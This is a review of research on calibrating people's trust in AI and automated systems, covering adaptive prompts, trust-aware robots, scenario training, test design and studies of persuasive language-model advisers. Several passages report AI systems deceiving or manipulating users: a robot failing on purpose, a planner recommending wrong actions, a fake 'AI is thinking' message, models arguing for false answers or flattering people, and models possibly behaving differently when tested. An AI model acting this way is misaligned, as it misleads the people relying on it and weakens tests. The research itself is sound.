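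Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI add arguments for its answer when a user's trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

One test used a real language model and 30 lay people in each group. When the model adapted in this way, users with low trust rejected 44% of its correct answers, compared with 65% when it did not. Users with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 56% without the adaptation. In a separate experiment, ten-second pauses at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance.

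These experiments give better evidence about timing than the pothole study because some participants saw the same kind of explanation in every case. This generally helped less than showing explanations only when trust was very high or low. Showing doctors supporting arguments in every case lowered their accuracy. Part of the benefit of the well-timed arguments may have come from making participants wait 15 seconds while they read.

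The method responds to how much users trust the AI, without checking whether they trust it too much. Someone who rates their trust in a nearly perfect system at 9 would still receive arguments against its answers. Users also had to rate their trust after every case. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of earlier answers instead, their best estimates correlated only about 0.5 with users' own ratings and were poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust.

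### A robot that plans around its user's trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot infers its human partner's trust from her actions and chooses its own accordingly. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, its partner can let it continue or take the object herself.

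The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when something important is hidden. The model has these parts:

- The *state* consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot knows, and the partner's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it doesn't know.
- The robot's *action* is to reach for one of the remaining objects.
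- Its *observation* is whether the partner intervenes.
- The *reward* is the number of points the pair earns for each object.
- A *model of trust*, based on data from 222 people, predicts how trust changes after each success, failure or intervention.

| What happens | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The partner takes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

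With these rewards, the partner should let the robot take the glass only if she thinks it will succeed more than 75% of the time. She can always let it take a bottle, because dropping one carries no penalty.

The robot keeps a probability for each level of its partner's trust and updates these probabilities after every action. To simplify, suppose her trust is either low or high, and the robot initially gives each a 50% chance. She would stop it from taking the glass 80% of the time if her trust were low and 20% of the time if it were high. If she stops it, the probability that her trust is low rises to 80%. If she lets it take a bottle, the robot learns little about her trust, because nearly everyone would allow that, but her trust will probably increase if the robot moves the bottle successfully.

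The robot then looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected total reward. Suppose the partner would let it take the glass 40% of the time now and 80% of the time after watching it move the bottles. If the robot never drops anything, the glass is worth 1.2 points on average now and 2.4 points later. The bottles have to be moved anyway, so the robot should start with them.

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the glass first. In an online experiment with 201 people, who watched videos of the robot, partners of the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, they never intervened for the can and intervened 71% less often for the glass. Pairs with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more points in both experiments.

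The robot never failed in these experiments, so people could only trust it too little. A robot designed only to maximize trust might therefore have done equally well. A fixed rule to move the safest objects first, with no estimate of trust, might also have worked, but no group tested one. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports that other researchers have since used a similar hidden-state model to predict when people will rely on an AI's recommendations.

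Chen and colleagues tested the planner's response to over-trust only in simulation. They gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. The best plan was to reach for the can first. If the partner didn't intervene, which suggested that her trust was high, the robot deliberately failed to pick up the bottles so that she would stop it from taking the glass. This plan lost 1.36 points on average, compared with 1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

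### Whose interests a trust-managing system serves

A robot that drops bottles on purpose misleads its partner for her own good. She makes a better decision about the glass, but her trust in its handling of bottles becomes less accurate. Telling her that the robot can't handle glasses would be better, but the robot in these studies couldn't speak.

The same technique could work against the user. The planner's reward table defines success. If a company replaced it with one point for every recommendation the user accepts, the system would choose actions that increase acceptance, whether or not the recommendations were good. It might start with easy tasks to build trust and then recommend the company's most profitable product. To the user, its early behavior would look the same as a helpful robot's.

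A system can manipulate its user even when both have the same goal. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear before entering a building. When they assumed that people with low trust tend to do the opposite of what the robot recommends, the best plan for the mission was sometimes to recommend the wrong action. Adding a reward for gaining trust discouraged this, because trust in the simulation rose only when a recommendation proved right. Real people may also trust a friendly voice or a confident tone, so a system with the same reward could learn to use those instead.

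Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show that a robot can exploit people's assumption that its actions make sense to pursue its own objective more efficiently. In their user study, a robot that did this communicated more through its actions and got people more involved. Influencing a user's trust is therefore not always harmful. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, note that either partner can deliberately help or hinder calibration.

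A company could also have an interest in users trusting its AI too little. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant for doctors may worry more about over-reliance, for which it could be liable, than about doctors who ignore good advice. They recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust, and they oppose using such models to misrepresent what the AI is doing. Yet in one of their own experiments, they showed users with low trust an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds when no extra reasoning was taking place, and the message did not help.

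Users would not know from disclosure alone which goal the system is pursuing. An auditor could find out more by secretly making the system less reliable and checking whether it still tries to maintain users' trust. Most of the evidence of manipulation comes from simulations, which show what trust-aware planners can do but not how often companies use them to manipulate users.

### Estimating reliability as the system runs

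In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that continually compares estimates of the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the chatbot displays a warning or encouragement. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and the system logged 144 steps.

When people without financial expertise did the financial tasks, it recorded over-trust on 20 of their 27 steps, under-trust on the other seven, and calibrated trust on none. Those steps came from only three people, and the figures depend heavily on how the system made its estimates.

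Every session began with the participant classed as under-trusting because of how the initial estimates were set. The chatbot's trustworthiness started at 0.925, its language model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test. Each participant's trust was estimated from a questionnaire and started between 0.540 and 0.746. A participant would have needed to average more than 6 out of 7 on the questionnaire to count as calibrated. Neither estimate measured how likely the chatbot was to do the participant's task correctly.

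Some of the measured over-trust was also an artefact of timing. A hidden researcher sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers and lowered its trustworthiness score before the participant saw the answer. The participant's trust score could change only after she had read and rated the answer, so even a participant who noticed every flaw immediately could appear to over-trust the chatbot for one step.

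The thresholds were so low that the system found a problem on 103 of the 144 steps. Users who see a warning or encouragement that often may stop noticing it. On 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where a warning was the only intervention, the trust estimate didn't change. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six over-trust cases where the researcher tried it, because a correction raised the chatbot's score. Improving the answer is often a better remedy for over-trust than a warning, but here the researcher's own judgment determined how much the score rose.

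To detect over-trust or under-trust, an adaptive method needs a live estimate of the system's reliability on the current case. Ding and colleagues used a general test score and a hidden person's judgments. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves, and Chen and colleagues gave the planner the robot's chance of failure. Srinivasan and Thomason used no such estimate, so their method can't distinguish over-trust from deserved high trust.

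A bad reliability estimate can make an adaptive method worse than none. Suppose the car's software estimates its own reliability in snow at 95%, when it is really 70%, and correctly estimates the driver's at 90%. When she sensibly takes the wheel, the software will classify this as under-trust and prompt her to hand back control. A passive display showing 95% would also mislead her, but it wouldn't prompt her to reverse a good decision.

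A system with a good estimate of its own accuracy, however, may not need to manage trust at all. If a drone's estimated accuracy in a storm is only 50%, it could hand each picture to the operator. Prompts are more useful when the choice should stay with the operator, for instance because only she knows how much time she can spare.

No such estimate is possible for decisions without a known correct answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* adds that an AI's advice can change what its user wants, and so change the standard she judges it by. If a financial assistant persuades a cautious saver to value growth over security, its risky recommendations will fit her goals better than before.

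For tasks that have correct answers, Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating the system's reliability from models of its sensors and algorithms, and estimating the user's skill from trial runs. Those runs would have to cover storms as well as clear weather.

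## Training operators on scenarios where reliability is known

Training corrects a user's trust before she starts working, rather than during the work as adaptive prompts do. An instructor can put a driver through a dozen simulated snowstorms and tell her after each one what the car got right and wrong, so that she adjusts her expectations while mistakes are harmless. To do this, the instructor has to know how reliable the car is in snow.

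That requirement leads to an argument about what training can achieve:

1. Calibrated trust has a target value, which is the system's actual reliability. Without it, an instructor can raise or lower a trainee's trust but can't tell which would be an improvement.
2. Reliability depends on the situation, so one system has many target values.
3. A target value is therefore available only for a well-characterised scenario, meaning a situation that someone has specified closely enough, and tested often enough, to know the system's reliability in it. "Snow" is too vague if the system copes with light snow in daylight but not with a blizzard at night.

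Except by luck, training can teach operators how much to trust a system only in scenarios where its reliability is known. It can still teach them to notice when they are in a situation where the system has not been tested.

A haulage company training drivers for self-steering lorries might find in tests that the steering system handles 98% of hazards correctly in clear weather and 60% in snow. If the lorries meet 90% of their hazards in clear weather and the other 10% in snow, the system's overall reliability is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

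A driver who learns only this average will overestimate the system by 34 percentage points in snow. If she handles 90% of snowy hazards correctly herself, she will leave the system steering when she should take over, because it would make 40 mistakes per 100 hazards and she would make 10.

The average also depends on the share of hazards that lorries meet in snow. At a mountain depot where that share is 40%, the same system would be 82.8% reliable overall. The company can reuse the separate figures for clear weather and snow there, but not the 94.2% average.

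### Why instructors have to stage failures

Trainees seldom happen to see a reliable system fail. If a system is 99% reliable in some scenario and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is 0.99ⁿ, which takes 299 trials to fall below 5%. At two minutes each, those trials would take about ten hours for one scenario.

| Reliability in the scenario | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance of seeing no failure in 20 trials |
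|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | Almost none |
| 98% | 149 | 67% |
| 99% | 299 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 98% |

Instructors have to stage failures because routine drills, like many of those that American Patriot missile crews practised before the 2003 Iraq war, give trainees little chance to learn what a failure looks like.

Staged failures can distort trust too. If the lorry fails in five of 20 practice drives, it will seem 75% reliable to the trainee. The instructor can tell her the true figure, but she may disregard it, as participants in Rechkemmer's experiment disregarded false figures. It would be safer to label failure drills clearly as drills and also show trainees the results from a large set of real test runs.

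### Drivers who learned a system's limits

*Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when people learn where an automated car fails. Of the 56 drivers recruited, 48 finished the experiment. Each sat in the passenger seat of a simulated car, with an emergency stop button, for two drives of about ten minutes around a university campus.

Every full drive included five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly stepped in front of the car, a roundabout where the car did not give way, and traffic lights in fog. A weak version of the system could handle one of the five, and a strong version could handle four.

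Before the second drive, the researchers explained the system's limits to 21 people with the weak version and 12 with the strong one. For example, they said the supplier had saved money on the camera, and that cheap cameras work poorly in rain, snow and fog. They gave reasons instead of simple rules so that people could anticipate other problems, such as a pale lorry against a bright sky. The other 15 people tried both versions without an explanation.

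| | Weak, before | Weak, after | Strong, before | Strong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32% | 65% | 54% | 71% |
| Crashes per drive | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Needless stops per drive | 0.48 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |

With the strong system, neither crashes nor needless stops changed significantly. With the weak system, all 21 people crashed on the first drive but only eight on the second. People ended up trusting the two systems about equally, although the strong one could handle four times as many hazards.

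The wording of the trust question may explain this apparent miscalibration. Khastgir and colleagues told participants that trusting the system meant believing that it "does what it says on the box". The explanation in effect added the weak car's trouble with fog and rights of way to that description, so a failure in fog would still match it. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, participants could trust both cars to fulfil their contracts while knowing that the weak car's contract covered much less. Nobody asked them how many of the five hazards each car could handle, so the ratings can't show whether they overestimated the weak one.

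Whether people crashed probably also affected their ratings. They gave their first rating of the weak system soon after crashing in it, and most gave their second after a drive without a crash. The groups were too small to establish that trust in the two systems was equal.

It is unclear whether people with the weak system crashed less because they learned where it would fail or because they became more cautious everywhere. Their needless stops suggest at least some general caution. The weak system could handle only one of the five hazards, so unless people stopped repeatedly for that one, most of their needless stops came on ordinary stretches of road. However, needless stops increased partly because each drive ended at the first crash, which made the first drives shorter and left fewer chances to stop.

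Practice could also have helped, because the drive after the explanation always came second. To control for experience, the study included 15 people who received no explanation, and their trust did not change between drives. But they switched systems between drives, and the researchers compared only their trust ratings, not their crashes.

The scoring rules Khastgir and colleagues used favored stopping even when a crash was unlikely, so the needless stops they interpret as a sign of distrust may have been sensible choices. Participants lost 10,000 points for a crash and 200 for a needless stop, and gained 200 for a correct stop. Ignoring the few points lost while the car stood still, stopping was the better choice whenever the chance of a crash was above about 2%. A person with perfectly calibrated trust would therefore have made many needless stops. The threshold would be higher on a real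 road, where braking suddenly can cause a collision.

### Where drivers and engineers disagree

An instructor without test results might ask the engineers how reliable the system is. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, compared engineers' answers with drivers' expectations. Three engineers who were developing a small self-driving car for a Dutch campus rated from 1 to 5 how reliably it would handle nine urban situations. Then 62 students and university employees, none of whom had used an automated vehicle, approached the same situations in a simulator. The simulation paused before the car had to act, and participants rated how sure they were that the car could handle the situation.

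Drivers' median rating was one point lower than the engineers' in three situations (involving a bus, a pedestrian crossing and a roadblock) and one point higher in two (a junction and an uphill road). The ratings did not differ significantly in the other four.

Many drivers seem to have judged the car by how well they could see the danger. At the junction, 61% expected the car to behave safely, often because the other traffic was easy to see or because they assumed the sensors would work. The engineers worried that the car might not detect a crossing truck or follow the priority rules. A truck that is obvious to a person may be difficult for software to identify, so people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where they should intervene.

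The engineers were not always a better guide. The spread of their scores for the roundabout implies that the three of them rated it 1, 4 and 5. Their median of 4 matched the drivers', so the drivers' trust was well calibrated by the study's standard, but matching the median of three experts who disagree that much is weak evidence of calibration.

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the car was not yet ready for road tests and that its real reliability was unknown. Their study therefore shows that drivers' and engineers' expectations differed, but not whose were right. It also shows that a simulator can build trust without evidence. Drivers' general trust in automated vehicles rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 7, although they never saw the car deal with any of the nine situations.

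### Preparing people for failures

Knowing about a possible failure can keep people from overreacting to it. In a simulator experiment at Ulm University, 47 people played a game on a tablet while riding in an automated car. Beforehand, researchers told about half of them that large reflective surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and let them experience a malfunction in practice. This preparation did not noticeably lower their trust before the main drive.

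For some people in each half, the car malfunctioned during that drive and made a safe emergency stop. Among the 11 who had not learned about malfunctions, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 out of 7 and then recovered to about 5.6. Trust hardly changed among the 12 who had learned about them.

The groups were tiny, and the researchers tested each group's change separately instead of comparing the two groups directly. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the practice. Steady trust is desirable only if it started at the right level. Nobody had established how often this car would malfunction, so the other group's drop in trust might have been an overreaction or a sensible response to new evidence.

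Operators need to know how to respond when a system fails, as well as when to doubt it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson and colleagues (2021) had 30 teams of three operate a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team was a researcher's accomplice who played an autonomous agent. Teams whose training emphasised the agent's shortcomings kept steadier trust in it when failures occurred, but they performed no better than teams with ordinary training. Teams that had practised passing on information at the right time overcame more of the agent's failures.

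### Choosing which situations to show

Training time is short, so instructors have to choose the most informative situations. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people how a robot behaves when its choice of action matters most. They call a situation *s* critical if

max Q(*s*, *a*) − mean Q(*s*, *a*) > *t*

where Q(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the robot expects after taking action *a*, and *t* is a threshold. The maximum and the mean are taken over all available actions, so the difference is what the robot would lose on average by acting at random.

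For example, a car on an empty road might value steering left, going straight or steering right at 9, 10 and 9 points. The best action is only 0.7 points better than the average, so the situation is not critical. If the car comes up behind a slow vehicle and only steering left avoids a crash, the values might be 8, −20 and −20. The difference is now 18.7 points.

Huang and colleagues trained two systems to steer on a simulated motorway, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. On average, they crashed at similar rates, once every 700 time steps for the first and once every 640 for the second. But the less-trained system failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. The researchers took the most critical tenth of 10,000 moments from each system's driving, sorted those moments into ten groups by similarity and chose the most critical one from each.

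They then divided 60 people into three groups. One group saw these critical moments, one saw random moments and one saw a one-minute drive. Everyone saw both systems and said how likely they would be to take control of each one in a set of new situations. People who had seen the critical moments were significantly more likely to take control of the worse system. The other two groups showed no such difference. Self-reported trust differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

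Because the comparison combined seven situations, it shows that people identified the worse system but not whether they would have intervened in the right places. It is still useful evidence that well-chosen examples can help people see a difference they would miss in averages and ordinary viewing.

The method can miss important moments because it relies on the system's own estimates to decide which moments are critical. A car that has not learned to stop for pedestrians may not rate a pedestrian as critical, and a trainee would have to notice that the examples included no pedestrians. People aren't good at noticing such omissions. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72 people judged systems that played the video game Pong. They trusted a system much less after seeing it make a wrong move at a critical moment, but not after seeing examples that left out an important kind of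 moment. Instructors should therefore add situations from their own list of hazards.

### How testers characterise a scenario

Testers can start from the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. For self-driving vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain, which might cover certain roads, speeds and weather. A driver who knows the domain's limits knows when she should expect to take over, but not how reliable the vehicle is within them, so testers still have to divide the domain into scenarios and measure reliability in each one.

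One way to find scenarios is to ask how each part of the system could fail. For the Warwick campus drives, independent safety experts followed ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. They started from functions such as braking, path planning and object detection, identified a hazard for each and turned it into an event on the road. But the choice also depended on which events the simulator could reproduce, so a course built this way will leave out dangers that are hard to simulate.

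Testing every combination of conditions takes many runs. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of road and three levels of light make 60 scenarios. To be 95% confident that a system is more than 99% reliable in one of them, testers need 299 runs without a failure, by the same calculation as for trainees. All 60 scenarios would take 17,940 runs, and more if any run failed. Using fewer, broader scenarios saves money, but the average for a broad scenario can hide conditions in which the system is less reliable. Simulated runs cost less, but their results depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces conditions such as snow.

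Users also need to know how thorough the tests were. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates what developers know and communicate about a system on five dimensions. At level 1, developers have not addressed the dimension; at level 2, they have taken basic steps; at level 3, they have studied it systematically; and at level 4, they have covered it comprehensively, including how people and the system work together. A system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it.

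The researchers, most of them at the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, scored two examples. In one, an analyst who monitors compliance with nuclear agreements asks ChatGPT (running GPT-4) questions about nuclear science. In the other, a seismologist analyzes data from Italy with PhaseNet, a model that detects the arrival of earthquake waves in ground recordings.

| Dimension | Some requirements for level 3 | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
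|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Systematic tests on the user's actual task, with an estimate of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Measurements of several known weaknesses, and advice on when not to use the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | An approximate but faithful understanding among users of how the system works | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Tests of resistance to misuse, and confidential handling of users' data | 2 | 1 |
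| Usability | A tested interface and comprehensive training | 3 | 1 |

The performance score depends on how well developers know a system's performance, not on how good that performance is. PhaseNet reaches level 3 because tests on Italian data show it finds about 80% of the wave arrivals, give or take five percentage points. ChatGPT stays at level 2 because results were available for general science questions but not for nuclear ones. This is the right distinction for calibrating trust because an operator can plan more safely around a system she knows to be 60% reliable in snow than around one nobody has tested there.

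Steinmetz and colleagues found only one public set of nuclear science questions, with 100 items. If a model got 80 of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be eight points higher or lower. For a single topic with 20 questions, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide for an analyst to know which topics to check most carefully.

The ratings alone can't calibrate trust, because "level 3" indicates only that test results exist, not what they are. The researchers demonstrate the scoring but don't test whether it helps users, and acknowledge that some criteria are subjective.

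### Why an average score is not enough for current models

A lorry driver can guess that snow will cause trouble, but the failures of general-purpose AI models are harder to anticipate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly.

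The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a family counted as correct only if a model answered every variant correctly on all four runs. A user who sees a model count the mugs correctly once can't assume it will count correctly in the next picture.

If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that errors cluster in certain families. This helps with training because instructors can teach a pattern but not random errors. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, so a user could learn to check a model's reading of an image more carefully than its arithmetic.

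The percentages don't measure how reliable these models are in everyday work. Kelly and colleagues built every family from a question that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrongly, so the test is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be.

What operators learn about one model may not apply to another with a similar overall score. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that such models can differ substantially in what they do well. Accuracy at counting stayed low, between 4.6% and 27.5%, even as overall accuracy rose from model to model. A company that switches to a higher-scoring model may need to retrain its staff on different weaknesses.

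Even a detailed test can be a poor guide to behaviour in use. Kelly and colleagues limited their test to single questions without outside tools. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step of a 50-step task will finish without an error only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent. Users also send blurrier pictures and vaguer questions than testers do. And a model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

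Testers can find differences between a model's reliability in tests and in real use by checking a random sample of real cases. If a model is 98% reliable in tests but gets only 180 of 200 real cases right (90%), instructors should teach the lower figure and find out what the tests missed.

### When the system changes

A software update can make operators' training out of date. If an update raises the lorries' reliability in snow from 60% to 95%, drivers who learned to take over in snow will keep doing so, even though they handle only 90% of snowy hazards correctly themselves. An update can also raise average reliability but make the system less reliable in one scenario. This is more dangerous because operators may hear only that the system has improved.

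The company can reduce this problem by keeping its test scenarios and repeating them after every update. It then needs to retrain drivers only on scenarios where the result has changed enough to affect what they should do. An average would be less useful here because it could stay the same while the right decision in snow changes. But the approach requires control over updates. Users of an online assistant may not know when its provider has changed the model, so organisations that train people when to rely on one should ask for a fixed version.

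### When operators meet something nobody tested

Some operators will face unfamiliar systems as well as unfamiliar situations. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes military coalitions that form quickly and share AI tools. An analyst may have to use a partner's software without any training on it. The enemy may change its behaviour or try to deceive the software, and there may be no time to collect and label new data.

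One proposal is that the software should help people judge its reliability on the spot, by explaining its outputs and by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, as when a blurred picture could show either of two vehicles. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, as when a vehicle has camouflage that was not in the model's training data. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

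In their example, an analyst learns from an explanation that a model identified a vehicle by its camouflage. She doubts the answer because she knows that the enemy paints different vehicles alike. When a vehicle with a new pattern appears, an explanation alone might mislead her, but high epistemic uncertainty indicates that the vehicle is unlike the model's training data.

Tomsett and colleagues present this as a proposal, not an experiment, and call the example somewhat contrived. Such signals would complement training on known scenarios but could not replace it. Analysts would need practice reading the signals, and testers would need to measure how often they appear when they should, so that analysts know if, for example, a warning catches only half of unfamiliar vehicles.

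### Decisions without a right answer

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that calibration makes three assumptions that many real decisions don't satisfy: someone knows the right answer, the benchmark for judging the AI stays the same, and the question is fixed. Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction between small-world problems, whose options and possible outcomes people can list, and large-world problems, where they can't. In their example, a hiker looking for the shortest path has a small-world problem, while deciding whether to continue, wait or turn back is a large-world problem.

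In their view, experimenters often turn large-world problems into small ones without saying so. An experimenter who gives people a list of options and a scoring rule has already done much of the difficult work of deciding. Participants only have to decide whether to accept the AI's answer, which is just one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could also follow a rule she chose in advance, such as never walking in a storm, or take small steps she can reverse.

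The first assumption requires right answers only for the training cases, not for every case an operator will meet. A hospital can train doctors on old scans with diagnoses that later tests confirmed, as long as new patients resemble the old ones. Parts of a large-world decision can also have right answers. Perhaps nobody knows whether a business should expand abroad, but its managers can learn how often an AI gets foreign tax rates wrong.

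Repeated tests can keep a benchmark current when the software changes, but they can't help when the user's goals change during the conversation, because no earlier test could have measured the system against goals she did not yet have.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the question is fixed. Practice at accepting or rejecting an AI's answers could even make operators less likely to ask whether they are working on the right question. Instructors could include cases in which the AI answers correctly but the best response is to ask something else. This would teach a useful habit, but it would not be trust calibration in the sense used here, because operators would have no reliability figure to aim for. Guo and colleagues' method for measuring reliance is more precise, but Benk and Sokol point out that it also requires a settled problem.

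Scenario training therefore remains useful despite the objection, but only for well-defined problems. Lane-keeping, baggage screening and reading scans mostly qualify, but choosing a career with a chatbot's help does not, even if the chatbot gets every fact right.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and remain aware of automation bias (Article 14). Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has also required providers and users of any AI system to take measures to give the staff who work with it sufficient "AI literacy".

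The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also proposed replacing companies' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Employers should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

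Article 13 of the EU AI Act may be the Act's most useful provision for scenario training. It requires providers of high-risk systems to tell users what accuracy to expect and which known circumstances could affect it. Instructors could build scenarios from that information, but the Act does not require them to stage failures or check whether trainees' trust matches the figures.

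## Experiments with conversational assistants

Drivers can learn where a lorry's steering fails because the steering does only one task. This is harder with a conversational assistant, which answers questions about tax, medicine, films and grammar through the same text box and is more reliable on some questions than others. It may describe a common tax allowance correctly but invent the rules for a rare one in equally fluent prose.

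A conversational assistant's wording is most of the evidence a user has for judging its answer. It both gives the answer and suggests how much to trust it. If the user doubts the answer, the assistant can argue for it. A car's confidence display, by contrast, is separate from its steering, so engineers can correct one without changing the other.

### Learning from an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is by talking to it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. The questions were so counterintuitive that students got about half right, no better than guessing.

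Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each question, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether she switched to its answer.

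| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 420 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: 420 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: online adults, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: online adults, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

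In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. When participants received ground-truth feedback, they followed the adviser with a perfect record more often than the one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to how often they followed the advice.

The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser, because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95% on average. The result again depended on feedback. Without it, the gap between 38% and 48% was small enough to be chance. The table leaves out the half of the students who saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

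Since the adviser was arguing against a correct answer, following it was always a mistake. Two thirds of the people whose adviser had a perfect record made that mistake. They had good reason to trust it, because it had disagreed with them twice before on questions where they had also felt confident, and the feedback had shown that it was right both times. Even a well-earned level of trust did not protect them against a single wrong answer, because rejecting it required discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad.

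Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Most of their results fit this conclusion. In the fourth experiment, for example, people who disagreed with the AI adviser in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. The third experiment fits less well, because feedback not only lowered the share who followed the bad adviser from 48% to 21% but also raised the share who followed the good one from 38% to 67%. Assistants apparently still have to earn the trust of people who are sure of their own answers.

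The design also removed a clue that people often have in ordinary life, which is how often an adviser agrees with what they already believe. Every adviser agreed with exactly two of the participant's first four answers, and half of those answers were wrong, so she could not use agreement to judge the adviser's accuracy. Normally, a person might be right about 90% of the things she feels sure of. On two-option questions about those things, an adviser that was always right would agree with her 90% of the time, and one that was always wrong would agree 10% of the time. She could therefore test an assistant by asking about subjects she knows well, although its accuracy there may be a poor guide to its reliability on other subjects.

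Participants noticed some bad arguments. In the third experiment, without feedback, advisers persuaded participants in 81% of early disagreements when defending the right answer and 48% when defending the wrong one. But resisting a false claim did not make people warier of the same adviser later. In the second experiment, participants judged the always-right adviser wrong less often than the other two, but followed all three equally.

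People resisted false claims better when they were surer of their own answers. Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave a model an advantage of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident in their answers, and about one point when they were 50% confident. People usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, which is when they are least able to resist false claims.

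Ordinary users get feedback on some subjects but not others. A programmer can run the code an assistant writes, but someone who asks whether to leave her job may never learn whether the advice was good. Four conversations were enough in these experiments because the advisers' records were so extreme. If an assistant is right 95% of the time on one subject but only 85% of the time on another, a user would have to check about 50 answers on the second subject to notice the difference.

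### AI advisers and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some online participants played the adviser. People ended up choosing the AI adviser's answer in 83% of conversations and the human adviser's in 65%. A perfect record made the AI much more persuasive but did not significantly help the human advisers.

The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions, and experts such as physics teachers might have done much better. The advisers' messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. A participant could learn from the feedback that her human adviser had been right and still remember that the explanation made no sense.

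Models that flattered people in their first message persuaded them more often, though the AI's persuasiveness did not depend on flattery alone. The flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may have been a sign that a conversation was already going well.

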